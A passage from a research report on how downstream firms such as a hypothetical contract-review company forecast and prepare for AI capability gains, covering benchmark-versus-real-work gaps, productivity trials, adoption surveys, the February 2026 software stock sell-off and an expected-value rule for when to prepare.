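Models also do worse on real work than on test tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with OpenAI's and Google's reports on their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, horizons estimated from the ECI were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or a delay of about 18 months at the current pace. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the trend implied, so the delay may be getting longer.

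Naam's larger figures are conversions from an index, not measured horizons, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. But OpenAI's own findings support the direction of the comparison. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported in November that its models did worse on tasks assigned by employees than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to do and to verify. People disagree about what the gap means.

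### Work that a program can check

Reinforcement learning suits coding and maths because a program can judge each of many attempts within seconds. Someone choosing a research direction may wait months to learn whether they chose well, and may never find out. This suggests models will improve fastest on verifiable tasks, meaning those whose results somebody can check quickly and clearly.

METR's November 2026 results fit that pattern. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimisation tasks. METR also gave models two tests of judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

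Models' judgement is nevertheless improving. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This can be consistent with the first result if a design can clear METR's bar without being one its staff would use. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish, partly because a human has to grade every attempt. A firm whose work depends on judgement therefore has no equivalent of the 3.6-month doubling time.

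METR also needs more than benchmark scores to assess a model. When it assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, it had the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, but it still sent Anthropic a questionnaire, interviewed an Anthropic staff member and ran a few tests of its own (METR, 2026). In one of those tests, the model did open-ended research and wrote a report.

Work that takes judgement can become checkable. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) cites an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than human experts. Choosing between ideas takes judgement, but the benchmark results showed which predictions were right. It becomes easier to train AI systems to make any judgement once somebody has recorded enough outcomes.

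Redmere could always check a renewal date, but it couldn't check a decision to accept a liability cap from a supplier the customer can't replace, because the consequences may take years to appear. A lab or a rival with a large archive of proposed edits, marked to show which ones lawyers kept, could use the lawyers' approval as a substitute for that check. Redmere might therefore do better to ask who holds such an archive than how difficult the judgement is.

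### When the tests pass work that people reject

A program may also check the wrong thing. SWE-bench Verified gives a model the code of an open-source project and a description of a problem. According to Epoch AI, one set of tests then checks whether the model's fix solves the problem, and another checks whether everything else still works. The project's maintainers look at much more than that when they decide which changes to accept.

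METR (2026) paid four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 AI-written changes, nearly all of which had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. Reviewers can be inconsistent, so METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of those, and METR divided each model's approval rate by that figure. A model with a 34% approval rate therefore scored 50%.

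Even with this allowance, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed. On average, models scored 24 percentage points lower when judged by maintainers than on the automated tests. Some of the rejected changes broke other code or failed to fix the problem, and others were just badly written.

The study also shows how a score can rise without much benefit to users. Claude Opus 4 did barely better with the maintainers than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Mainly, many attempts that would once have failed the tests now passed them and fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mostly on quality. A firm reviewing the code would therefore have seen most of the progress with Sonnet 4.5, after the benchmark score had already risen with Opus 4.

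METR also found weak evidence that maintainer approval was rising more slowly than the test score, by 9.6 points a year. When METR included only models that had set a record, the difference shrank to four points a year, with a standard error of 12. The gap was closing in one of the three projects. The overall gap is much better established than its growth.

OpenAI has described the opposite fault in coding benchmarks, where tests written for one particular fix reject other valid ones. That fault seems to matter less here, since METR's maintainers found a valid change for only one of the 27 problems they reviewed on which the tests had rejected a model's change.

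The AI models had a single attempt and no feedback, while a human developer would normally revise the work after a review. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the rejected changes, and it tested no models newer than September 2025. The study shows how far a test score can overstate usable work, but the gap may be smaller for newer models. Redmere has the same problem with its own checks. A program can confirm that an edit removes a forbidden term, but the customer's lawyer may still refuse the wording.

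### Exposure scores for occupations

Some economists rate the tasks that make up each job instead of using benchmarks. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) used O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. It counted a task as exposed if a language model, alone or with software built on top of it, could halve the time the task takes at the same quality. Human raters and GPT-4 both applied this rule. The paper estimated that 80% of US workers could see at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and 19% at least half. About 15% of tasks were exposed to a language model alone, and 47 to 56% when the extra software was included.

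Records of actual use provide a check on those ratings. The Anthropic Economic Index sorts conversations with Claude by O*NET task. *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026), by Anthropic's economists Massenkoff and McCrory, compares these records with the 2023 ratings. Of the tasks in the records, 97% had been rated feasible. Tasks that a language model could speed up by itself made up 68% of use but only about 15% of all tasks. So the ratings were good at identifying where people would use AI.

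The ratings were much worse at showing how soon tasks would be automated. In computing and mathematical jobs, 94% of tasks were rated feasible, but Claude's recorded use covered only 33%. Some of the gap may come from people using other companies' models, since the records cover only Anthropic's. Use is also a loose measure of automation, because someone who asks Claude about a task may still do most of it themselves.

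Contract review consists almost entirely of reading and writing text, so nearly all of it would have counted as exposed in 2023. Redmere could have learned from such a rating that its market was at risk, but not whether the risk would arrive in 2024 or 2030. The threshold is also a poor measure of automation, because a task can meet it by taking a reviewer half as long and still need the reviewer.

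### Tests made of paid work

A more direct approach is to give models samples of the work that people are paid for. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) covers 44 occupations, including lawyers. Experienced professionals based the tasks on their own work, and other professionals compared a model's answer with a human's without knowing which was which. At launch in September 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human on just under 48% of tasks, and GPT-5 did so on about 39%. OpenAI reported 71% for GPT-5.2 that December and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

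The *Remote Labor Index*, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in October 2025, tests AI agents on 240 projects, such as product designs, animations and building plans. Freelancers had already completed each project, typically in about 11 hours, and human evaluators judged whether a client would accept the AI's version. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects, and GPT-5 on 1.7%. The top score was still under 5% in early 2026, though the strongest models have improved a great deal since then.

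GPT-5 therefore looked close to a professional on one test of paid work and nearly useless on the other, within about a month, mostly because the tasks differed. GDPval mainly asks for a document, spreadsheet or presentation and supplies the files needed. Many Remote Labor Index projects need specialist software, several kinds of file and a consistent visual result. A firm could have drawn opposite conclusions about remote work depending on which result it read.

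Contract review looks more like GDPval, since the contract and the customer's rules are available as text. An 83% score is therefore more relevant to Redmere than a 5% one, but it doesn't show how reliable the model is. A grader can prefer the model's review for its clarity even if it misses an uncapped liability. GDPval also gives the model everything it needs at the start, while Redmere's reviewers sometimes have to call the customer to learn why a rule exists. METR suspects that the gap it found between test scores and usable code also affects other benchmarks of this kind, including a version of GDPval.

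### Ability profiles

The methods so far treat each task as a whole. Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, instead break it into the abilities it demands. Their method, ADeLe, rates a task on 18 scales, such as attention, reasoning and specialist knowledge, each running from zero to five or more. They wrote a rubric for each scale and had a language model rate about 16,000 questions from 20 existing benchmarks.

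Next, they worked out a profile for each AI model. A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it has an even chance of success. A statistical model can then use the ratings for a new question to predict whether a particular AI model will answer it correctly. For well-known models such as GPT-4o, the predictions were correct about 88% of the time.

How impressive ADeLe's predictions are depends on how often the model succeeds anyway. If a model answers 80% of questions correctly, always predicting success is right 80% of the time. Still, ADeLe can predict with some success which questions a model will get right, something an average score can't do.

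Redmere could rate its own tasks now. Extracting a renewal date might need level 2 attention and level 1 legal knowledge, while deciding whether to accept a supplier's liability cap might need level 4 knowledge of the customer's business. Redmere would then only need to forecast the next model's profile. A model with strong legal knowledge and weak attention to long documents would put different tasks at risk than a model with the opposite strengths would.

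Nobody publishes forecasts of those profiles, so Redmere would have to extend 18 trends instead of one. Most of the evidence also comes from questions with short, checkable answers. Answering the liability question requires facts that may not be in the contract, and a more capable model could not make up for missing facts.

### How well do people judge what AI can do?

A manager who skips all of this and estimates the latest model's effect on the firm by trying it may get the estimate wrong. A randomised trial suggests that even experienced professionals can misjudge how AI will affect work they know well. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and forecast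 how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used a code editor called Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

| | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
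| Measured result | 19% more |

The developers forecast that AI would shorten a 100-minute task to 76 minutes, but with AI it took 119. After doing the work, they had barely changed their minds and still thought AI had saved them time. The best models could then solve about half of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, so predicting a time saving from the benchmark would also have been wrong.

Becker and colleagues tested 21 possible explanations, partly by labelling 143 hours of screen recordings. They found evidence for five, evidence against six and no clear evidence on the other ten. The setting was demanding for AI because the projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards, and the developers knew them well. Earlier studies, several of which used simpler, artificial tasks, had found that AI made people faster. Redmere's reviewers know their customers' rules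 and past disputes, so they are more like the developers in this trial than the people in the earlier studies.

The sample was small, and METR puts the 95% interval for the slowdown at 2 to 39%. The tools also dated from early 2025. In August 2025, METR began a larger trial with 57 developers, ten of them from the first study, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that the returning developers were 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. The new recruits were 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower.

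METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder.

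Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI. AI saves 5% of the time on eight of them and 80% on the other two, so it saves 20 hours out of 100. If the developer leaves the last two out of a trial, the trial will measure a saving of only 5%.

METR's February post calls the new data very weak evidence for the size of the change, while its *Progress Report* (2026) says more plainly that recent models speed developers up materially. Recent models probably do speed developers up, since nearly all the known biases hide gains, but the size of the speedup is very uncertain. METR (2026) tried a cheaper method on 5,305 coding sessions by seven of its own staff, using a language model to estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. This gave time savings of 1.5 to 13 times, depending on the person. The researcher treats those figures as a soft upper limit and thinks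 the true productivity gain is substantially lower.

People also generalise badly from one AI success to another. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform as Expected?*, collected about 19,000 judgements, across 79 kinds of task, from people who saw how a model had answered one question and said whether they expected it to get another right. People tend to assume that anyone who can answer a hard question can answer a related easy one, which is often true of people but less often of language models.

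Vafa and colleagues then examined how well models would answer the questions people would choose to give them. When mistakes had serious consequences, larger models such as GPT-4 could do worse than smaller ones, because their better answers encouraged people to trust them with questions they would get wrong. Similarly, a manager at Redmere who watches a new model handle a difficult indemnity clause may stop checking its work on renewal dates, even though success on the first task is weak evidence of success on the second.

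Chan and colleagues recommend that AI companies measure automation directly, for example by tracking how researchers divide their time, because benchmarks and opinion are weak evidence. They point out that existing benchmarks mainly cover software engineering and leave out work such as choosing research ideas. A firm could similarly log how long its reviewers spend on each contract. The log wouldn't predict what the next model can do, but it would show whether review times had changed since the last one.

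### A forecast made domain by domain

In early 2025, Epoch AI published a forecast of what the next generation of models would and wouldn't do by the end of that year. The forecast predicted that labs would train these models with about ten times the computing power used for GPT-4. If better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given result every five months, a tenfold increase is equivalent to about 17 months of algorithmic progress (3.3 halvings). Ten more months of better algorithms would bring the total to about 27 months.

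The author then predicted where the progress would appear, using the rule that models would more or less solve the kinds of task at which they already showed some skill and improve slowly at the rest. The author put programming and maths in the first group. Long, coherent work and acting independently on a computer went in the second, partly because of Moravec's paradox, the observation that skills which evolved early in animals tend to be harder for machines than abstract reasoning.

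| Domain | Forecast for the end of 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Programming benchmark | 90% on SWE-bench Verified | 80.9% |
| Competitive programming | Better than any human | In September an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the main university contest's world finals, where the best human team solved 11 |
| Large software projects | Still couldn't write a compiler for a language as complex as Rust | In February 2026 a team of Claude agents wrote a working compiler for C, a simpler language |
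| Maths | 75% on FrontierMath, but no original research | 40.7%; original results followed in 2026 |
| Using a computer | Enormous progress, but still unimpressive | OSWorld score rose from 24.5% to 72.6% |
| Long, coherent work | Limited progress | METR's longest time horizon rose from about one hour to almost five |

The forecast was too high on both benchmarks in the domains where it expected the most. A score of 90% on SWE-bench Verified may have been unrealistic, since Epoch AI later estimated that 5 to 10% of its tasks were flawed, and models would have had to solve nearly every sound problem. On FrontierMath the forecast was right about the direction but too early, as the best score had passed 75% by September 2026.

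The forecast was more seriously wrong about long tasks. Its author thought that even two more years of progress probably wouldn't bring real independence and coherence within reach. METR's tasks test coherence over many steps, and the longest time horizon on them rose from about one hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours in November 2026. A firm that had followed the forecast would have prepared for better answers to short questions and been surprised by software that could work through a long project.

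The forecast holds up better on messy work. METR's long tasks end in a result that a program can score, and models do much worse on the jobs OpenAI's staff give them. So the forecast's distinction between abstract reasoning and independent action was less useful than one between work that is easy to check and work that isn't. Agents' existing skill was also a poor guide, since they struggled with the simplest computer tasks in early 2025 but completed most of the ones in OSWorld within a year.

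The author also predicted that most of AI's economic value would come from mundane abilities, such as keeping track of a long document, adapting a plan and learning from corrections, and that these would bring in more revenue than maths or programming skill. Sales figures can't settle this, because the coding tools that became some of the labs' best-selling products need both kinds of ability. Redmere's software depends heavily on the mundane ones, since it has to keep track of an 80-page contract and remember why a customer rejected the same wording last month. The author noted that the benchmarks of the time measured these abilities poorly.

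## How do downstream firms forecast and prepare, and when have they been surprised?

Downstream firms rarely publish forecasts that outsiders can check, as Epoch AI did with its domain-by-domain forecast, and nobody seems to have scored how well these firms predict what the next model will do. The closest evidence comes from surveys that ask firms how much they expect to use AI and how they expect it to affect their business. Enough time has passed to check some of the answers.

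### What firms expected, and what followed

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a representative sample of businesses whether they use AI and whether they expect to within six months. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, by Highfill and Samuels, compares the expectations for 2023 to 2026 with actual use six months later. The average gap was no more than two percentage points, according to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, though accuracy varied greatly between industries.

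The early forecasts were too high. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%, according to TechInformed's report on the paper. Adoption then briefly exceeded expectations, and lately the two have nearly matched. In late 2025, more than 20% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026. A two-point error is small at that level, but it would have been more than half of the 3.8% share reported in November 2023 in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Only 3.8% of Businesses Use AI to Produce Goods and Services* (2023).

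Firms' expectations also changed before their behaviour did. EIG, a US think tank, notes that the share of firms expecting to use AI began to climb in August 2024, while actual use stayed on its old trend until early 2025. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that about 9% of firms planned at the start of 2025 to use AI within six months, and that use at the end of June was in line with those plans. Both comparisons use data from before November 2025, when the Census Bureau changed its question from using AI "in producing goods or services" to using it in any business function. That change almost doubled reported use, so answers from before and after it aren't comparable.

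A firm that expects to use AI within six months is mostly describing its own plans, and it can be right about them without knowing what next spring's model will do. National totals also hide individual mistakes. If one firm plans to adopt AI and doesn't, while another adopts it without having planned to, their errors cancel out in the total. In the latest comparison, two sectors, finance and professional services (which includes law firms), still underestimated how fast their own use would grow.

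Between November 2025 and January 2026, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia about AI use and its effects for *Firm Data on AI*. About nine in ten said AI had made no difference to jobs or productivity at their firm over the past three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut jobs by 0.7% over the next three years.

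Nobody can check those forecasts until about the end of 2028. Yotzov and colleagues give a reason to trust them. Executives on the same panels forecast their own firms' sales and staff numbers every quarter, and those forecasts closely match the results a year later. But sales usually change little from one year to the next, and Yotzov and colleagues warn that extrapolating from AI's recent past can lead to major errors.

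In early 2025, UK executives expected AI to cut jobs by 0.8% over three years. By the turn of the year, they expected a cut of 1.4%. Executives chose from five answers, and Yotzov and colleagues counted any expected fall of more than 5% as 7.5%, even if an executive expected to halve the workforce. The average is therefore a poor guide to the few firms that a new model could upend, and those firms have the most reason to forecast it.

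### Testing each release

Many firms don't try to predict the next model in detail and focus on finding out quickly what it can do. They usually use a private test set, because a lab is unlikely to have trained on unpublished tasks. tianpan.co recommends keeping the tests fixed and plotting each release's score, so that the firm can see the trend on its own tasks.

The set has to be large enough for the pass mark. Redmere wants evidence that a model handles 99.5% of clauses correctly. When a model makes no errors on *n* test clauses, the highest error rate that is still plausible (at 95% confidence) is about

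3 / n

Redmere therefore needs about 600 clauses without an error to support its 99.5%. If the model makes two errors, Redmere needs about 1,260. These figures assume that errors are independent, but difficult contracts produce several at once, so 600 clauses from 15 contracts are much weaker evidence than 600 from 100 contracts.

A regression check tests whether a new model fails on work that the old one did well. Suppose the old model got 980 of Redmere's 1,000 test clauses right and the new one gets 985. The new model may have fixed 15 errors and introduced ten. A split at least that uneven happens by chance about four times in ten, so Redmere has little reason to think the new model is more accurate. It can still read the ten new errors, and if eight of them concern limits on liability, it should keep the old model for those clauses or rewrite its instructions before switching.

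A new model can differ from the old one in more than accuracy. It may refuse different requests, respond more slowly or react differently to the same instructions, according to tianpan.co. It may also split text into billing units differently, which changes the cost of processing a contract. Redmere would want to check all of these. If it can switch models by changing a setting, it can run these checks in an afternoon, and if the new model does worse on its tasks, it can keep the old one until the lab retires it.

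Larger legal tech firms also spread their risk across model suppliers. Harvey is built on OpenAI's models but uses Claude too, according to Goodman's *How legal tech and Anthropic are responding to the SaaSpocalypse*. Canadian Lawyer's *Anthropic legal tool jolts share price of global legal data leaders* reports that CoCounsel, Thomson Reuters's legal assistant, combines models from OpenAI and other vendors. In early 2026, Goodman thought Legora's reliance on Claude could be a weakness. By September, Legora was testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

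A second supplier would have kept a product running in June 2026, when Anthropic had to suspend Claude Fable 5 for everyone. Maintaining one takes extra work even when nothing goes wrong, because each model needs its own instructions and tests. A second supplier does not protect a firm when several labs improve together, or when the labs start selling a product like the firm's. Most evidence about these habits comes from engineers' advice and companies' accounts of themselves, so it is unclear how many smaller firms follow them.

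### Building for a model that doesn't exist yet

Some firms go further and design for a model they expect. On the podcast 20VC in April 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that start-ups could either assume that models will stay as they are and patch their weaknesses, or assume that models will keep improving at the same pace. He thought that 95% of start-ups should assume continued improvement, but that many were patching weaknesses instead. OpenAI would "steamroll" those start-ups, he said, simply by making its next model better.

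Brad Lightcap, then OpenAI's chief operating officer, suggested in the same interview that investors ask a company whether a hundredfold improvement in the model would excite it. OpenAI could tell which companies would be excited, he said, because they kept asking when the next model was coming and wanted to try it first. *Pushing the Frontier* (Pike, 2024) credits this test to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, but the transcript and The Decoder's *Sam Altman explains why OpenAI might steamroll your AI startup* attribute it to Lightcap.

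Lightcap also said the mistake he saw most often in large companies was assuming that GPT-4 was as good as the models would ever get. Phones and cloud computing had changed little once companies adopted them, so these companies expected the same of AI. Lightcap and Altman had a commercial interest in persuading customers otherwise, but progress since 2024 shows they were right that the models would keep improving.

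The test is useful for spotting products that exist only to cover a model's weakness, but it doesn't consider what customers could do with a better model. Redmere would pass because a much better model would cut its review costs. Such a model might also let the customer's legal department review contracts without Redmere. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sends Legal Tech Market Warning With New AI Tool* (2026) reports that Harvey's leaders have said they are competing against improvements in AI models. Harvey is also among the companies most eager to get new models.

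The test doesn't give a date either, and the date matters most to a firm with a payroll. In July 2024, Pike, a developer then working with teams building on language models, tried to estimate one from two public remarks. The investor Nat Friedman had said that a new generation of large models takes about three years, which pointed to early 2026. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, had said that models would reach PhD level in about a year and a half, which pointed to December 2025. Pike estimated that the next huge leap would come around the end of 2025.

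OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, so Pike's forecast was about four months late, which is respectable for a guess about one product. But the first reasoning model arrived less than two months after his post, and within five months o1 had beaten every older model on Epoch AI's index. Pike had expected smaller gains in the meantime and had warned that another lab might make the leap before OpenAI. Still, a team that planned around his date for the leap would have planned around the wrong event, because the gain came from a new way of training rather than from the next big pretraining run.

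A post on tianpan.co warns against this dependence on a supplier's release schedule. It advises firms to make a better model "upside, not oxygen", meaning that the product should work today and improve when the model does. A plan to ship only after the next release is a research bet, and the firm should label and fund it as one.

tianpan.co doesn't tell firms to ignore progress, and it suggests some questions for separating a bet from a wish. The firm should be able to state what has to improve and by how much. It should know whether that improvement lies on an existing trend. Somewhat longer tasks next year would, while a model that suddenly stops making up facts would not. And it should check that the model is really the obstacle, since many apparent failures of the model come from giving it the wrong documents or poor instructions, which the next release won't fix.

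Redmere can follow both pieces of advice. It can write the software that lets a model approve routine contracts by itself, and run it now alongside its reviewers without acting on the result. Comparing the model's decisions with the reviewers' shows how often the model would have been wrong. If a later model reaches the pass mark, Redmere can start acting on its approvals, and if none does, the reviewers are still doing the work customers pay for.

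### The software sell-off of February 2026

The clearest recorded surprise for companies in this position came from a product release, and the stock market reacted within days. On 12 January 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Cowork, an agent that works with the files on a user's computer. On 30 January it added 11 plugins for jobs such as sales, finance and marketing. Axios reported the same day that the legal plugins would review documents and flag compliance risks (*Anthropic bolsters enterprise offerings with Cowork plugins*, 2026). Anthropic offered the plugins as a research preview to paying users and had billed them as a fairly minor update, according to Nolan (*Anthropic's Claude triggered a trillion-dollar selloff*, 2026).

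The following Tuesday, 3 February, shares in legal publishers fell in London and Amsterdam before the US market opened, and the selling then spread. The table combines figures from two Reuters reports published on consecutive days, *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026) and *Global software stocks hit by Anthropic wake-up call on AI disruption* (2026).

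| Company | Main business affected | Fall on 3 February |
|---|---|---|
| LegalZoom | Online legal services | 19.7% |
| Thomson Reuters | Westlaw legal database | 16% on Nasdaq, nearly 18% at one point |
| RELX | LexisNexis legal research | 14% |
| Wolters Kluwer | Legal and compliance information | About 13% |
| London Stock Exchange Group | Financial data | Nearly 13% |
| Omnicom | Advertising | 11.2% |
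| FactSet | Financial data | 10.5% |
| Morningstar | Investment research | 9% |

A basket of US software shares fell 6% that day and the Nasdaq 100 fell 1.6% (Easton, Ren and Reinicke, *Anthropic AI tool sparks selloff from software to broader market*). ITPro's *Why Anthropic sent software stocks into freefall* puts the loss for the main index of large US software companies at $830 billion over six trading sessions. The press called the episode the "SaaSpocalypse", after software as a service (SaaS), or software sold by subscription.

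On 5 February Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and FactSet's shares fell about another 10%. On 20 February it announced a tool for finding security flaws in code, and shares in security companies fell. By 23 February the software index had lost 25% since Cowork launched, according to *Investors Panic Over Agentic AI*.

The next day Anthropic announced that Cowork would connect to products from DocuSign, LegalZoom, Salesforce and others, and LexisNexis said it was building the legal plugin into its own AI system. Thomson Reuters gained 11% and RELX 5.5%, according to Goodman. Software shares still fell again, reaching their low in April, more than 26% below their late-January level.

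Software stocks then recovered almost all of their losses. The largest software fund rose 41% between 13 April and 12 October, leaving it about 1% below its level a year earlier (Ehsan 2026, *Everyone Declared Software Dead in April*). Analysts also raised their forecast of the sector's 2026 profit growth from 13.8% at the end of March to 20.6% (Sunil 2026, *US software stocks hit 2026 highs as AI disruption fears fade*).

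That upgrade raised expected profits for the year by only about 6% (1.206 / 1.138), so investors must also have been paying roughly a third more for each dollar of those profits than in April. Most of the rebound came from a change in their expectations for the years after 2026. The figures don't show that the legal publishers recovered, because they cover the whole software industry and security companies made some of the largest gains.

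### A jump, a launch or a mood?

The plugins ran on models that Anthropic was already selling, so they weren't a capability jump. Anthropic's *Customize Cowork with plugins* explains that every component is a file that users can edit. Damien Behan of the law firm Brodies told Goodman that the legal plugin was in effect a set of instructions, free to download and usable with any language model. Michael Kennedy of Addleshaw Goddard, another law firm, said that "technically, none of this is new".

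Opus 4.6 came out two days after the steepest share price falls, on 3 February. It can explain some of the later selling, especially of financial data companies, but it was close to Anthropic's own trend line. Even a firm that tracked benchmarks perfectly would have had no warning of the 3 February falls.

Most of what the plugin did was also public. Harvey and Legora had been selling AI tools to lawyers for more than two years. Other vendors already sorted incoming confidentiality agreements automatically, though few of the largest US companies used the feature, according to a former head of legal operations at Netflix. Anthropic said on its website that licensed attorneys should review everything the plugin produced.

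The one new thing about the launch was that a company that supplied models to legal software makers was now offering lawyers a finished workflow. Goodman says no maker of such models had done this before. Shares in companies with large legal businesses fell 13% to 20% that day, two or three times as much as software shares in general, which suggests investors were reacting to this product in particular.

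But prices were already falling. The software fund dropped 15% in January, its worst month since 2008. Tuesday was its sixth losing day in a row, a run that began on 27 January, three days before the plugins existed. About a week before the sell-off, a weak forecast had cut the market value of SAP, Europe's largest software company, by around $40 billion. Of the large US software companies that had reported results, 71% had beaten revenue forecasts, compared with 85% for the technology sector as a whole. Thomson Reuters had lost nearly half its value over the previous year, according to Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business*.

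Investors also sold shares in companies that a legal plugin could hardly hurt, such as Fujitsu and several private lenders. Some of the lenders had lent to software companies, which helps explain why their shares fell, though the connection to contract review is remote. The product launch seems to best explain where the selling started and which companies lost most, and market nervousness why it spread so far.

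Investors were largely right about the labs' direction, given the run of legal launches that began in May, but they seem to have overestimated how fast disruption would come. Rebecca Wettemann, who runs the research firm Valoir, said in October that it "didn't happen anywhere near as fast" as some on Wall Street had expected. One strategist quoted by Sunil now expects the real test in the second half of 2027, when new data centres could make AI coding a bigger threat to software companies.

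Share prices were a poor guide for a firm like Redmere in any case. The legal strategist Richard Tromans thought the plugin might displace companies that do basic contract review, and noted that few of them are publicly traded. Shares in Thomson Reuters fell, though it owns a large body of legal material that a plugin can't replace, while most of the small companies most exposed had no share price. Meanwhile, private investors were still eager to back the stronger specialists, and Harvey was in talks to raise money at a valuation of $11 billion, up from $8 billion.

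Redmere would have learned more from buyers. Mark Allen, who runs legal operations at the property company Zillow, told Bloomberg Government that some legal tools amount to "glorified prompts", and that many legal departments could build their own with an AI subscription their company already pays for. Sheena Ferrari, who has run legal operations at three technology companies, was less tempted because she would have to hire someone to set the plugin up, and she thought specialist vendors still had better connections to the other software her team used. Redmere could have spent a week asking its ten largest customers whether they would build their own tools.

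### When to prepare and when to wait

A firm that has a forecast still has to decide whether it is strong enough to act on. Let *p* be the probability that the change arrives within the firm's lead time, *L* the loss that preparing now would avoid if it does, and *C* the cost of preparing. Preparing pays if

p × L > C

or, put another way, if *p* is greater than *C* / *L*. Only an arrival within the lead time counts, because if the change comes later the firm can start later and still be ready.

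Suppose Redmere is considering a version of its product that lets routine contracts through without a reviewer. The engineering, insurance and customer consent would take six months and cost $0.4 million. If a good enough model appears and Redmere isn't ready, it expects to lose $2 million in subscriptions to rivals. Preparing is therefore worthwhile if the probability of such a model appearing is above 0.4 / 2, or 20%.

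To estimate *p*, Redmere needs to know how much better models must get. Say its private tests suggest that the model needs about four times today's time horizon on this kind of work, which is two doublings. Redmere isn't sure of that, and thinks there is about a two-in-three chance that the true figure is within a factor of two of its estimate, which makes the standard deviation one doubling. With a doubling time of *D* months, models gain 6/*D* doublings in six months, and

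p = Φ((6/D − 2) / 1)

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point.

If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it doubles 1.67 times in six months and *p* is 37%. Preparing costs $0.4 million and avoids an expected loss of $0.74 million, so Redmere should start. If the horizon doubles every seven months, it doubles 0.86 times in six months and *p* is 13%. The expected loss is then $0.25 million, less than the cost of preparing, so Redmere should wait. Preparing is worth its cost if the doubling time is shorter than about 5.2 months.

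The central forecast for the model is a little over seven months on the fast trend and 14 months on the slow one, both beyond the six months. A firm that planned around the central date alone would wait in either case, which would be a mistake on the fast trend.

Redmere doesn't have to settle which doubling time is right. If it gives the fast trend a probability *q* and the slow trend the rest, its overall chance is 0.37*q* + 0.13(1 − *q*), which passes 20% once *q* is above about 30%. How sure Redmere is about the improvement it needs matters just as much:

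| How far off the "four times" estimate might be | *p*, doubling every 3.6 months | *p*, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| A factor of 1.4 either way | 25% | 1% |
| A factor of 2 either way | 37% | 13% |
| A factor of 4 either way | 43% | 28% |

When the expected date is further away than the lead time, greater uncertainty strengthens the case for preparing, because more of the possible dates fall within the lead time. In the bottom row, Redmere should prepare under either trend. A better private test set might move it up a row, which could be well worth the cost when Redmere is deciding whether to spend $0.4 million on a doubtful project.

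The rule overstates the case for preparing now. If the model arrives in the second month, Redmere will be four months late even if it starts today, so it saves less than the full $2 million. Redmere can also reassess in a month, when another release or another METR estimate may have changed the odds. But the work keeps some of its value if the model arrives in month eight, so the money isn't all lost when the forecast fails. A cautious firm might therefore start with the stages that are useful regardless, such as the test set and the trial alongside its reviewers, and leave the insurance until *p* is clearly above the threshold.

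A doubling time doesn't help Redmere predict the other event it fears, a lab selling contract review itself. Redmere has to use judgement for that, which was not very hard in February 2026. Within days of the plugin launch, Andy Wishart, chief product officer of the contract software company Agiloft, told Bloomberg Government that he saw it as a first version. He expected more from Anthropic and possibly from OpenAI or Microsoft. Anthropic's next legal launch came in May, and the other two companies had followed by October. With the same costs and a six-month lead time, Redmere would have had reason to start work in February if it had put the chance of that May launch at one in five or higher.

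## What do AI labs know before a release, and what do they tell their customers?

In February 2026 Redmere would have had to guess whether Anthropic planned more legal products, while Anthropic's product teams would have known. Labs also learn what their models can do before their customers do. They choose how large a model to train and when to begin, they measure its performance throughout training, and their staff use it before most customers can.

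### What a lab can see first

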